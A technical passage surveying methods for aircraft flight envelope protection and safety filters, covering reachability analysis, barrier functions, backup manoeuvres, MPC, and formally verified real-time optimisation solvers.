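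Aeronautical engineers use "envelope" for several different sets. *Methodologies for Adaptive Flight Envelope Estimation and Protection* (Tang, Roemer and colleagues) distinguishes the conventional envelope, which engineers establish with wind-tunnel and structural tests, from the immediate envelope, the states the aircraft can get to within a short time using limited inputs. It also distinguishes viability, meaning that some input keeps the aircraft inside a given set throughout a period, from reachability, meaning that some input takes it into the set at some moment. A safety filter needs both, because the aircraft must stay within the limits throughout and end in the terminal set. *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Over-Actuated Aircraft* (Yin, Chu and colleagues, 2020) defines the envelope as the states that an aircraft can get to from steady flight,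 and return from, within a set recovery time. This definition doesn't require the aircraft to respect an altitude floor or geofence during the return, so it is better suited to studying loss of control than collisions.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Let $\ell(x)$ be the margin by which the state $x$ meets its tightest limit, negative if it breaks one. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the smallest margin along the best possible path over the next $T$ seconds:

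$$V(x,T)=\max_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{0\le t\le T}\ \ell(x(t)).$$

If $V$ is zero or more, some series of inputs keeps the aircraft within its limits for $T$ seconds. Trying every series is impossible, but $V$ also solves a partial differential equation,

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial T}=\min\Big\{0,\ \max_{u}\ \nabla V\cdot f(x,u)\Big\},\qquad V(x,0)=\ell(x),$$

where $f$ now stands for the rate of change of the state. The computer starts from the limits themselves and lengthens the horizon little by little. The zero in the equation is there because a longer horizon can only lower the worst margin. When $V$ stops changing, the states where it is still non-negative form the recoverable set.

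For the dive, the solution settles at $V=z-v^2/2a$, where $z$ is the height above the floor, $v$ is the sink rate and $a$ is the acceleration of the strongest pull-up. $V$ is the height left after a full pull-up, and it is zero at the 62.5 metres found earlier.

This method gives the largest possible safe set, because the maximum covers every allowed input. The solution also supplies the best input at the boundary, and Tang and colleagues point out that a controller can keep the aircraft inside the set by applying that input whenever it reaches the boundary. In flight, the filter only has to look up values in a stored table.

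The usual method stores $V$ on a grid with a point for every combination of values, so the table grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 20 values for each variable, three variables need 8,000 points, and the eight in the X-62A model need 25.6 billion. That grid is still coarse, because its heights would be more than 200 feet apart across the 4,000-foot band used in that aircraft's tests. With 100 values each, the eight variables need $10^{16}$ points. Refining the grid increases the computing time even faster than the number of points, because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. In 2020, Yin and colleagues reported that the largest aircraft problem anyone had solved directly had four variables, or six if the equations could be split into smaller groups.

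Tang and colleagues stayed within this range by using three states, airspeed, flight-path angle and height, for NASA's Generic Transport Model, a model airliner of about 22 kilograms. They found that an elevator stuck at 5 degrees shrank the set noticeably. For known actuator faults, they propose computing a library of these sets on the ground and interpolating between them in flight.

A variant limits the commands instead of mapping the recoverable states. In *An optimal control framework for estimating autopilot safety margins*, Govindarajan, de Visser and colleagues choose a trial range for an autopilot's pitch command and compute the worst path that any command signal within that range could cause. They adjust the range until even the worst signal keeps the aircraft within its limits. An AI agent could then issue any command within the range until the next update. The guarantee covers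 only the prediction horizon, because the method doesn't require the path to end in a terminal set. The researchers warn that a short horizon makes the margins look larger than they are, and suggest a horizon of two or three times the system's time constant.

### Enclosing every path

Validated integration computes an enclosure, a region that provably contains every path that starts in a given box of states. An ordinary dynamical-systems solver computes only one approximate path from one starting state. Validated integration uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up.

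In the X-62A model, for example, the load factor $N$ lags its command $u$ according to $\dot N=(u-N)/\tau$. Suppose the time constant $\tau$ is 0.5 seconds, the command is 4 g, and the sensors put the present load factor between 1 and 1.2 g. The solver has to enclose all the values that the load factor could take over the next 0.1 seconds.

1. It guesses a box for the whole step, say $[1,\,1.8]$.
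2. Inside this box, the rate of change $2(4-N)$ lies between 4.4 and 6 g per second.
3. At these rates, load factor rises by at most 0.6 during the step, so it stays within $[1,\,1.2]+[0,\,0.6]=[1,\,1.8]$. The result fits inside the guess, and a standard theorem then guarantees that no path leaves the box during the step.
4. By the end of the step, load factor has risen by between 0.44 and 0.6, so it lies in $[1.44,\,1.8]$.

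The exact range at the end is 1.544 to 1.708. The enclosure contains it but is more than twice as wide, because step 4 combines the lowest start with the slowest rise, although the lowest start rises fastest. A better solver tracks how the rate of rise depends on the start. With one more term of the Taylor series and a bound on the error from the omitted terms, it returns $[1.54,\,1.716]$.

Hobbs and colleagues noted that checks at sampled moments can miss what happens between them. Validated integration avoids this problem because the box in step 3 covers the whole step, not just its end.

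The enclosure gets looser over many steps. If a square set of states turns through 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. If each box is then turned and boxed again, after eight steps, a full turn, the enclosure is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the true set has not grown. Programs such as CORA and Flow* reduce this growth by using shapes that can tilt or curve with the set.

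An enclosure can show that a state is recoverable by following the aircraft under the backup controller into the terminal set, as the boxes do in the spacecraft filter of Abate and colleagues. If the starting box is wide enough to include the sensor errors, the result covers them too. Engineers can also enter uncertain quantities as ranges, such as a maximum pull-up acceleration between 15 and 20 m/s², but the result then holds only if the real aircraft lies within those ranges. A state that fails the check may still be recoverable, because the enclosure may be too loose.

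### Ten thousand sampled flights

Yin and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a set from random samples, instead of a grid. They studied Lockheed Martin's Innovative Control Effectors aircraft, a design for an unstable, tailless fighter with 13 control effectors, including thrust vectoring. Their envelope has seven dimensions: height, speed, angle of attack, sideslip, and the rates of roll, pitch and yaw.

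Each simulated flight started from a random condition in steady, level flight. At each step, the team picked a random direction of motion and moved every control effector to the extreme that pushed the aircraft furthest that way, because purely random control inputs would tend to cancel out and leave the edges of the envelope unexplored. Hamilton-Jacobi theory supports this choice, since the best input always lies at an extreme when the equations of motion are linear in the controls. The team ran the equations forwards for 1.5 seconds to find states the aircraft could reach, and backwards for 1.5 seconds to find states it could return from. They kept the time short because the aircraft is unstable and these runs had no feedback to steady it.

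With 10,000 samples, the envelope stopped changing at the resolution the team used. They then replaced each sample with a small bell-shaped bump, added the bumps into a smooth density, and multiplied the forward and backward densities to give each state a score from 0 to 1. By their scaling formula, sampling in seven dimensions takes roughly 7,000 times less computation than a grid with 20 values per variable.

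They stored the envelope in a table and used it to protect a simulated aircraft in two manoeuvres. In one, the commanded angle of attack rose to 90 degrees and fell back within four seconds. The other combined large angles of attack and sideslip. The aircraft lost control in both manoeuvres unless the protection was on. Hard limits capped each excessive command. A gentler rule, based on the slope of the score, began earlier and reduced the whole command. In the combined manoeuvre, it also lowered the angle of attack to allow more sideslip.

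The team describes the estimate as guaranteed to be conservative because each sample comes from a flight that the simulator completed. That guarantee does not extend to the smooth envelope drawn through the samples, because the bumps fill in the space between and beyond them. The samples are also sparse, since ten thousand points in seven dimensions are equivalent to a grid with fewer than four points along each dimension. The envelope's edge also depends on a chosen cut-off. For the hard limits, the team counted a state as inside if its score was above about 0.011. A low score means that few sampled flights ended nearby, which does not necessarily mean that recovery is unlikely. The team could not check the envelope's shape against an exact answer because no other method could handle the problem. They showed only that it changed sensibly, growing with a longer recovery time, a lighter aircraft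 or working thrust vectoring.

A successful flight can prove that one state is recoverable in the model, but no number of successful flights can prove that all the states around it are. Govindarajan and colleagues make the same objection to testing a range of commands by simulation, because the tests may miss the one signal that breaks a limit.

### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

In the backup-set method, the computer simulates the backup manoeuvre from the present state at each control step, so it never has to map the envelope. The present state is safe if the whole simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a set of states that the aircraft never leaves under the backup controller.

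Singletary and colleagues state the theorem behind this check. Let $h(x)\ge 0$ describe the limits, and let $h_b(x)\ge 0$ describe a smaller set $\mathcal C_b$ inside them, which serves as the terminal set. Write $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ for the state that the backup controller reaches $\theta$ seconds after starting from $x$. The margin of the whole manoeuvre is

$$h_I(x)=\min\Big\{h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{0\le\theta\le T}h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big)\Big\}.$$

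If the backup controller keeps the aircraft in $\mathcal C_b$ once it is there, and the functions involved are continuous and never become infinitely steep, then the set $\mathcal S=\{x: h_I(x)\ge 0\}$ lies within the limits and the backup controller keeps the aircraft in it. The set is therefore control invariant.

The argument is the same as for recursive feasibility, with the backup manoeuvre in place of the MPC plan.

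The formula for $h_I$ is like the one for $V$, but it uses a single prepared manoeuvre instead of the best of all possible inputs. The computer therefore needs only one simulation, which is easy to run even with eight or thirteen state variables. However, $h_I$ never exceeds the true recovery margin and may be well below it. In the dive, a backup manoeuvre that pulls up at a comfortable 10 m/s² needs 125 metres. A filter with that backup would classify the aircraft as unsafe at 100 metres, although a harder pull-up would save it with 37.5 metres to spare.

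A filter can use $h_I$ as a barrier function, but it then needs the slope of $h_I$ with respect to every state variable. For the X-62A model, that means solving 64 extra equations alongside the original eight. Singletary and colleagues avoid this by mixing the request with the backup input:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{req}}+\lambda\,u_b,\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max\{0,\,h_I(x)\}}.$$

Far from the limits, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the request passes almost unchanged. At the edge of $\mathcal S$, $\lambda$ equals one and the backup takes over completely. A second theorem shows that this mixture also keeps the aircraft in $\mathcal S$. Because $\lambda$ depends only on the state, the filter alters a harmless request near the edge as much as a dangerous one. Black-Box Simplex, a related run-time assurance design, extends such checks to unverified backup controllers.

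### Control barrier functions

For equations of motion $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, a barrier-function filter allows only inputs that satisfy

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $h$ is the barrier function and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes. If $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$, the margin may shrink by at most a fraction $\gamma$ of its present value per second, so the aircraft may approach a limit quickly from far away but ever more slowly as it gets close. The function $h$ qualifies as a control barrier function only if every state in the safe set has an allowed input that meets the condition.

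To stay close to the request, the filter solves a quadratic program, a problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear limits:

$$\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{req}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h\cdot(f+gu)\ge-\alpha(h),\qquad u_{\min}\le u\le u_{\max}.$$

With roll rate and load factor as inputs, there are two numbers to find, compared with 80 for an MPC filter with 40 steps.

Height is an awkward barrier function because an upward acceleration $u$ changes the sink rate first and the height only later. The usual remedy is to apply the condition twice, which for the dive gives

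$$u\ \ge\ (\gamma_1+\gamma_2)\,v-\gamma_1\gamma_2\,z.$$

At 100 metres above the floor and a sink rate of 50 metres per second, with both gains set to 1 per second, the required acceleration is zero. It starts to rise immediately, peaks at 18.4 m/s² after one second, and brings the aircraft gently down towards the floor without reaching it. A filter that could plan the full pull-up would have let the descent continue for 0.75 seconds first. With both gains set to 2, the barrier filter does not intervene until the aircraft is 50 metres above the floor, and by then even a full pull-up ends 12.5 metres below it. The quadratic program gives no advance warning of this because it covers only the present moment.

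The function itself has to account for the aircraft's future motion. With $h=z-v^2/2a$, the Hamilton-Jacobi solution for the dive, a full pull-up always satisfies the condition, so the program always has a solution. For a complete aircraft, finding such a function is as hard as computing the recoverable set.

### Filtering the fins, then the command

Two papers from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) test barrier functions on a simulated missile that flies at 914 metres per second. *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (Autenrieb, 2025) puts a barrier-function filter after the flight controller, where it adjusts the fin angle to keep the angle of attack within bounds. The usual alternative is to clip the command before it enters the controller. When the command was 15 degrees and the limit was 10, clipping with a fast controller let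 the missile briefly exceed the limit. A slow controller prevented the overshoot but responded sluggishly to every command. The barrier filter kept the missile within the limit with the fast controller.

Autenrieb also accelerated the missile from 100 to 1,500 metres per second over 150 seconds, while an oscillating command repeatedly exceeded the missile's limits. Stall set the limit at low speed and structural load at high speed, and the filter kept the missile within both. The gains had to be chosen carefully in this study too, since one pair drove the fins to their maximum rate.

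These successes depended on an accurate model. When Autenrieb added steady disturbances, or made the missile's aerodynamic coefficients up to 40 per cent smaller than in the filter's model, the filter let the angle of attack exceed its limit, as clipping did. An added recovery term did not prevent the breach, but it soon brought the missile back within the limit, much as soft constraints do in MPC.

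A filter on the fins also interferes with the flight controller's feedback. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple unstable system. Its controller could tolerate a response about 2.5 times stronger or weaker than the model predicted, but it lost this tolerance while the filter was active, leaving the system at the edge of instability.

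They therefore moved the filter in front of the controller, so that it adjusts the reference command $r$. The flight controller and the missile together form one system, $\dot x=A_{\text{cl}}x+B_{\text{cl}}r$, and the barrier condition becomes

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(A_{\text{cl}}x+B_{\text{cl}}r\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The quadratic program now finds the safe command nearest to the requested one, which makes the filter a kind of reference governor. With a swinging command, the filter kept the missile's angle of attack within 15 degrees and its pitch rate within 30 degrees per second, while the unfiltered missile exceeded both limits. Engineers can add such a filter without changing a certified flight controller.

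Autenrieb and colleagues present the move as a way to preserve the controller's tolerance for error, but their analysis supports a weaker claim. The filtered command depends on the missile's state, so an active filter still adds feedback. In the missile test, the tolerable change in response fell from a factor of 6.6 to 2.4 when the filter became active. The text describes a filter on the fins in that test, while the results table labels it as a filter on the command. This may not matter here, because they conclude that the two filters behave the same on this missile. More usefully, they give a bound on how sharply the filter may respond to the state if the combined system is to stay stable with a chosen margin. A higher gain $\gamma$ lets the missile fly closer to its limit before the filter acts, but also sharpens the filter's response, so designers have to weigh both effects when choosing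 the gain.

### The case for MPC and for its rivals

| Method | Foresight | Computing in flight | Conservatism | Prepared offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | All possible inputs | Table look-up | Least, apart from grid error | The whole value function |
| Validated integration | One manoeuvre from a box of states | One simulation with sets | Grows with uncertainty and horizon | Backup controller, terminal set, error bounds |
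| Monte Carlo envelope | Sampled manoeuvres | Table look-up | Unknown, and possibly too lenient | Thousands of simulations and a table |
| Backup set | One manoeuvre | One simulation | Rejects states that only another manoeuvre could save | Backup controller and terminal set |
| Barrier function | Only what the function contains | A very small optimisation | Depends on the function and gains | A valid function and its gains |
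| MPC | Any plan within the horizon | A large optimisation | Rejects states that need a longer plan | Terminal set and terminal controller |

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the best choice when three or four variables can describe the danger. For a pull-up over flat ground, height, speed and flight-path angle may be enough. Engineers can also use the result to measure how much a simpler filter restricts the aircraft unnecessarily.

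The strongest argument for the backup set is that engineers can study one manoeuvre thoroughly, flying it at many speeds and weights and comparing each flight with the simulation. Validated integration adds protection against bounded errors but requires a more elaborate simulation. A barrier function suits limits that respond almost directly to the controls, such as angle of attack, where the filter must act within milliseconds and has little need to predict far ahead.

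Sampling can handle aerodynamics that the exact methods cannot. The Innovative Control Effectors model has 108 nonlinear terms from wind-tunnel data, and the simulations used them unchanged. Sampling is therefore a good way to find weak points in a design and to choose sensible limits for another filter, though it cannot provide the guarantee.

MPC is worth its larger computing load when one prepared manoeuvre is not enough. Near the corner of a geofence with the floor close below, a level turn to either side may cross the fence, while a climb followed by a turn stays inside. A backup-set filter whose prepared manoeuvre is the level turn would have to step in before that turn became impossible. An MPC filter can find the climbing turn by itself and let the agent keep control for longer.

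The two approaches also work together. A simulated backup manoeuvre that passes its check is a complete safe plan, provided its inputs fit the planner's time steps. The optimisation solver can start from it and look for a plan closer to the agent's request. If the solver runs out of time, the aircraft can still fly the backup manoeuvre.

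## Proving that the solver is correct and answers in time

Recursive feasibility guarantees that a safe plan exists at every control step, but the optimisation solver may not find it before the aircraft needs its next command. Solvers start from a guess and improve it repeatedly, and the number of iterations they need can vary greatly from one control step to the next.

### Late, wrong and missing answers

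In the earlier dive, the aircraft had 12.5 metres to spare when the agent repeated its request. If the flight computer had held the old command while it waited for the solver, the aircraft would have used up that margin in a quarter of a second at 50 metres per second. If the computer had flown the stored plan instead, the aircraft would have kept that margin, provided the model was right.

A wrong answer can do more harm than a late one because it may look correct. Most solvers accept a plan that meets the limits to within a small tolerance, and some return predicted states that do not quite follow from the planned inputs.

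When the solver returns no plan, it may be because no safe plan exists, perhaps because a gust exceeded the assumed bound, or because the solver failed to find one. If the solver can prove that no safe plan exists, the filter can switch to soft limits or a backup manoeuvre without waiting for the deadline.

The simplest way to meet a deadline is to stop the solver after a fixed number of iterations. Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025) call this "cheating" in *EIQP* because some answers end up further from the optimum than others. A safety filter can use a suboptimal plan, but many solvers produce plans that break the limits before they reach one that satisfies them, so stopping early may leave the filter with an unsafe plan.

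A solver can also run past its time limit. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes a car's controller that typically took 28 milliseconds to solve its problem but once took 5.74 seconds. With a limit of 90 milliseconds, the longest run took 104. The solver checked the clock only between iterations, and it counted processor time, which excludes any time the processor spends on other programs. About 12 per cent of runs reached the limit and returned the best answer found so far.

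Most guarantees about solvers apply only to convex problems, in which any plan that beats all its neighbours is the best plan overall. The aircraft's equations of motion are nonlinear, so the filter's problem is generally not convex. Engineers often replace the equations with a linear approximation around the previous plan, which gives a quadratic program:

$$\min_z\ \tfrac12 z^{\mathsf T}Hz+f^{\mathsf T}z\quad\text{subject to}\quad Az\le b.$$

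Here $z$ lists the planned inputs, $H$ and $f$ describe the score, and each row of $A$ and $b$ is one limit. A guarantee about the solver covers only the approximate problem, so the designer must handle the approximation error separately.

### Counting iterations

A gradient method takes a step in the direction that improves the score fastest, then moves the result back inside the limits. The number of iterations it needs depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. In the basic method, each iteration multiplies the error by at most one minus the inverse of this ratio, so cutting the error by a factor of 10,000 takes up to 917 iterations at a ratio of 100 and about 9,200 at a ratio of 1,000. Wu and colleagues point out that such a bound is not fixed if $H$ changes in flight, as it can when the computer makes a new linear approximation at every step.

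An active-set method starts with a guess at which limits the best plan touches, solves the problem with those limits treated as equations, then adds or drops a limit and solves again. It is often fast on small problems, but in the worst case the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Engineers can find the true worst case before the flight by dividing the possible starting states into regions where the solver takes the same steps. This takes a lot of computation, and it also assumes that $H$ and $A$ stay the same.

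An interior-point method approaches the best plan from a distance and reduces its error steadily. Wu and colleagues designed theirs so that the number of iterations depends only on the number of variables and limits, $n$, and the required accuracy, $\epsilon$. After scaling, the measure of error starts at $n+1$, and every iteration multiplies it by exactly $1-0.414213/\sqrt{n+1}$. The number of iterations is therefore

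$$N=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big((n+1)/\epsilon\big)}{-\ln\big(1-0.414213/\sqrt{n+1}\big)}\right\rceil.$$

With $n=80$ and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, this gives 485 iterations whatever the aircraft is doing.

The solver can also detect when a problem has no solution. It adds two variables, only one of which stays above zero in the limit, and which one it is shows whether a solution exists. In tests on 100 problems with no solution at each of several levels of numerical difficulty, the solver detected all of them, while two widely used solvers, quadprog and OSQP, missed some.

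They also tried it on a simulated AFTI-16, a research version of the F-16, with a control cycle of 50 milliseconds.

| Steps in the plan | Time to solve (ms) | Average breach of limits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 15 | 22.8 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 47.6 | 0.0009 |
| 25 | 86.3 | 0.0103 |

The solver met the deadline with up to 20 steps, but the aircraft began to exceed its limits slightly at 15. Wu and colleagues explain that longer plans make the problem numerically more delicate, so the same $\epsilon$ allows larger breaches. A smaller $\epsilon$ would remove them but require more iterations. They recommend ten steps on their desktop Mac. Ten steps cover only half a second of flight, but the filter in the earlier examples planned three or four seconds ahead. At this cycle time, four seconds would take 80 steps. If the solving time kept growing as it did between 5 and 20 steps,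 each solution would take about 1.4 seconds. A filter that plans that far ahead would need longer time steps or a solver that exploits the repeating structure of an MPC problem.

Later work has tried to make certified solvers faster. *A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with $O(n^3)$ Time Complexity* (2025) gives a method whose total arithmetic grows as the cube of the problem size $n$. For the solver in *EIQP*, it grows as about $n^{3.5}$, because the number of iterations grows roughly as $\sqrt n$ and the work in each as $n^3$. *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (2025) reports that earlier certified interior-point solvers typically take longer than the best solvers without a certificate, and seeks a method that keeps the guarantee but is fast enough to compete with them. *Time-Certified and Efficient NMPC via Koopman Operator* (2026) extends the approach to nonlinear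 systems by describing them with a linear model in more variables. Its worst-case bound is conservative, because in practice the number of iterations grows only as the fourth root or the logarithm of the problem size. A designer who relies on such a bound must still reserve enough time for the worst case.

### From iterations to milliseconds

A bound on iterations limits the amount of arithmetic, but the time it takes also depends on the compiler, whether the data are already in the processor's fast memory, and interruptions by other programs. *A direct optimization algorithm for input-constrained MPC* (2023) criticises the habit of reporting average times, because the control cycle has to be long enough for the slowest case.

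Wu and colleagues propose running their solver once on the chosen processor and using the measured time as its execution time, because every run does the same arithmetic. Their own measurements are a reason for more caution. In a simulated cruise-control problem, the solver took 0.065 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.008. They certify a time below 0.075 milliseconds, which is only 1.25 standard deviations above the average.

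Wikner, Arnström and Axehill (2026), in *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC*, measured the solver's worst-case computing time. Their 29-gram quadcopter computes new motor commands 500 times a second, so its small processor has 2 milliseconds for each set. They divided a range of flight states into regions where the active-set solver makes the same guesses, then timed one state from each region on the real processor. Some of the 1.18 million measurements exceeded 2 milliseconds. Timing the same number of randomly chosen states missed the worst case, and could have led an engineer to approve a solver that was too slow.

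The quadcopter would never reach many of the combinations of speed and attitude in that range. The team therefore fitted a smaller region around states recorded in flight and added a margin. Within this region, the solver took at most 1.375 milliseconds. When the team let the controller use the motors more freely, the same analysis predicted missed deadlines. In a flight with a still more aggressive setting, the solver overran its deadline during a descent and the quadcopter dropped below its target height.

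Fitting the region to recorded flights is riskier for a safety filter. An active-set solver needs the most computation when the plan touches many limits. A figure-of-eight flight looked demanding but was easy to compute because it touched none. A filter's plan touches limits when the agent commands something dangerous, which rarely happens in records of ordinary flying. Engineers would have to extend the region to cover simulated emergencies before timing the solver on it.

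Wikner and colleagues also relaxed some of the assumptions behind the formal guarantee. Their quadcopter ran an operating system that could affect the processor's state, and they left the effects of limited numerical precision to future work. Their result therefore rests on well-chosen measurements and is not a complete proof.

### A slow method with a simple proof

Cohen, Feron and Garoche (2020), in *Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control*, chose the ellipsoid method, which is easier to prove correct than to run quickly. It searches for the best plan by repeatedly halving the region that could contain it. With $n$ planned inputs, each plan is a point in $n$ dimensions, and an ellipsoid is a stretched ball in that space.

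1. Start with a ball of radius $R$ that contains every plan within the limits.
2. Test the plan at the centre. If it breaks a limit, cut through the centre and discard the half where the breach would be at least as bad. If it meets every limit, keep it if it is the best so far, and discard the half where the score is no better.
3. Find the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half, and test its centre in the same way.
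4. After a number of steps fixed in advance, return the best plan found.

Each new ellipsoid has at most $e^{-1/(2(n+1))}$ times the volume of the one before. With ten inputs ($n = 10$), the volume shrinks by at least 4.4 per cent at each step.

Suppose the plans within the limits include a ball of radius $r$. Until the method finds its first safe plan, its cuts discard only unsafe ones, so the ellipsoid still contains that ball. Volume grows as the $n$th power of the radius, so this can continue only while $R^n e^{-N/(2(n+1))}\ge r^n$. The method must therefore find a safe plan within about

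$$N=2n(n+1)\ln\frac{R}{r}$$

steps. With $n=10$ and $R/r=10{,}000$, that is about 2,030 steps. In a control cycle of 20 milliseconds, each step may take about 10 microseconds.

Finding a plan that is also close to the best takes longer. If the scores of safe plans differ by at most $V$, and the answer may be worse than the best by $\epsilon$, the bound becomes

$$N=2n(n+1)\ln\left(\frac{R}{r}\cdot\frac{V}{\epsilon}\right).$$

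For $V/\epsilon=1{,}000$, the example needs about 3,550 steps, or 5.6 microseconds each. If time were short, a filter could stop at the first safe plan, but it might then change the agent's request more than necessary.

The number of steps rises with the square of the number of inputs. The 40-step filter described earlier has 80 inputs and would need about 119,000 steps with the same $R/r$. Each step would have to update a matrix of 6,400 numbers in less than a fifth of a microsecond, which is far faster than an ordinary flight computer can manage. The method therefore suits a short plan, or one in which each input stays constant for a long time.

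The bound also fails if $r$ is zero, and this can happen just when the aircraft needs the filter most. Once the filter in the dive had made its smallest safe change, only one plan could keep the aircraft above the floor. A single plan has no ball of safe plans around it, so no finite number of steps is certain to find it. The filter could avoid this by stepping in earlier, while a range of plans is still safe, or by using soft limits. The range can be small, because halving $r$ adds only about 150 steps in the ten-input example.

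Cohen and colleagues handle this by limiting the starting states. They choose a maximum distance from the target state, tighten the limits enough to allow for every starting state within that distance, and compute the largest ball that still fits. If none fits, they reduce the distance and try again. The guarantee covers only starting states within the final distance.

### Writing the proof into the code

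A proof about the ellipsoid method does not rule out a wrong sign or a misplaced array index in the program. Cohen and colleagues therefore put the mathematical argument into the C code as special comments, which a checking program reads and the compiler ignores. The comments form contracts. A precondition states what must be true before a function runs, and a postcondition states what will be true afterwards. In simplified form, the contract for a complete solver looks like this:

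```c
/*@ requires norm(x0) <= 27;
    ensures  feasible(plan);
    ensures  cost(plan) <= best_cost + 0.25;
*/
void solve(void);
```

If the starting state is within 27 units of the target, the function must return a plan that meets every limit and has an objective value at most 0.25 above the best plan's.

The checking program, Frama-C, works backwards from the postcondition to find the weakest condition that would make it true. If a line of code sets `y = x + 1` and the postcondition is `y >= 0`, then `x` must be at least −1 beforehand. A second program, Alt-Ergo, then tries to prove that the stated precondition implies this condition. A precondition of `x >= 0` would pass.

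Neither program has any built-in theory of ellipsoids or optimisation, so the team had to define vectors, matrices, limits and ellipsoids in the contract language, then state the steps of the convergence proof as lemmas. One lemma, for example, is that if an ellipsoid contains every plan better than the best one found, and its volume is small enough, then the best one found is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. Contracts on small functions supply the details. The function that computes a vector's length, for instance, must return a positive number for any nonzero vector, which rules out a later division by zero.

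The lemmas rest on axioms. Cohen (2019) explains in *Formal Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control* that the checker requires a proof of every lemma but accepts the axioms as true. A false axiom could therefore let a faulty program pass.

Engineers describe the control problem in a short text file, and a generator produces the C code and its contracts. The checker examines the result, so a mistake by the generator should show up as a failed proof. A mistake in the text file may not, because the generator would write both the code and the contracts for the wrong problem. The proof also covers only the solver. Cohen and colleagues did not examine whether the whole controller would keep the machine safe.

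They demonstrated the method on a simulated laboratory helicopter, a rig with two motors that can rotate about three axes. The helicopter had to land without striking the ground. The controller planned six points half a second apart. With $R=322$, $r=8.06$, $V=162$ and $\epsilon=0.25$, the bound came to 5,528 steps, which corresponds to 16 variables: ten for the motor voltages and six more that the score appears to require. Allowing for rounding raised the bound to 6,817 steps, which took about 0.2 seconds on a desktop computer, or 29 microseconds a step. If the work grows as the square of the number of variables, a ten-variable step would take about 11 microseconds on the same machine, slightly more than the 10 available in the earlier example.

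### Rounding errors

The checker treats numbers as exact, but the computer stores about 16 significant digits. Rounding could shift an ellipsoid slightly and leave the best plan outside it, so Cohen and colleagues enlarge every ellipsoid by a factor $\lambda$, just over 1, that is large enough to cover the worst rounding error.

They first had to stop the ellipsoids from becoming too long and thin, because rounding errors grow with the ratio of the longest axis to the shortest. If every cut fell in the same direction, this ratio would grow exponentially. Their program therefore replaces an ellipsoid that has become too long with a shorter one that still contains every safe plan the old one did. Very short axes need no correction, since by then the method has already found a plan within $\epsilon$ of the best.

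For the helicopter, the team calculated $\lambda=1.000695$. The enlarged ellipsoids shrink more slowly, so the method needs more steps. The team worked all this out by hand and acknowledges that the result depends on equations no tool has checked.

Two parts of the calculation seem wrong. Stretching every axis of an $n$-dimensional ellipsoid by $\lambda$ multiplies its volume by $\lambda^n$, but the paper uses $\lambda^{n/2}$. With the correct power, the helicopter needs about 8,890 steps instead of 6,817. The value of $\lambda$ also looks too small. The paper's formulas give about 1.045 for the helicopter, which is above the paper's limit for convergence of about 1.004. Leaving out a factor of 8 in the bound on the ellipsoids' shape gives almost exactly the published $\lambda$. The guarantee for rounded arithmetic therefore does not follow from the published analysis, but the machine-checked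 proof for exact arithmetic is unaffected. The simulated landing still worked, and actual rounding errors are probably much smaller than the worst case.

Rounding also limits how small $r$ can be, because halving $r$ adds few steps but roughly quadruples the necessary enlargement. Wikner and colleagues compiled their quadcopter's solver with an option that lets the compiler rearrange arithmetic for speed, so an analysis that assumes a particular order of operations would no longer apply.

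### Faster methods with less proof

In *Experiments in Verification of Linear Model Predictive Control*, Davy, Feron and colleagues (2018) applied the same tools to an interior-point method, which needs far fewer iterations than the ellipsoid method. Their solver handles linear programs, in which the score and the limits are linear. It adds to the score a penalty that rises without bound as a plan approaches any limit, so its plans stay strictly inside the limits. It then increases the weight on the original score in steps, correcting the plan after each increase with one step of Newton's method.

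To prove something about a loop, the checker needs an invariant, a statement that remains true after every pass. Davy and colleagues use three:

- The plan meets every limit.
- The plan stays close enough to the ideal path for the next Newton step to work.
- The weight on the score grows at least as fast as a known geometric series.

The last invariant shows how many passes are enough, so the program runs a fixed number of them. The first invariant is useful for a safety filter because the solver could stop after any pass and still return a plan within the limits, at least in exact arithmetic. But the solver needs a safe plan to start from, and the filter's stored plan may lie exactly on a limit.

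The checker succeeded only when the team cut the argument into very small pieces. They gave each basic matrix operation its own function and contract, and added a lemma for almost every line of algebra. Proving a solver for 3 variables and 9 limits took about two minutes. The largest example they describe had 5 variables and 33 limits, and a few of its proof steps needed timeouts of 150 to 500 seconds. By their formula, the number of statements to prove grows with the square of the number of variables. A problem with 80 variables and 240 limits would generate about 60,000 statements.

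They also assumed, without having the checker prove it, that the program correctly solves its linear equations and computes the slope and curvature of the penalty. They took several optimisation theorems as axioms and ignored rounding. It is very hard to guarantee the numerical accuracy of methods like this one, which is partly why Cohen and colleagues chose the ellipsoid method.

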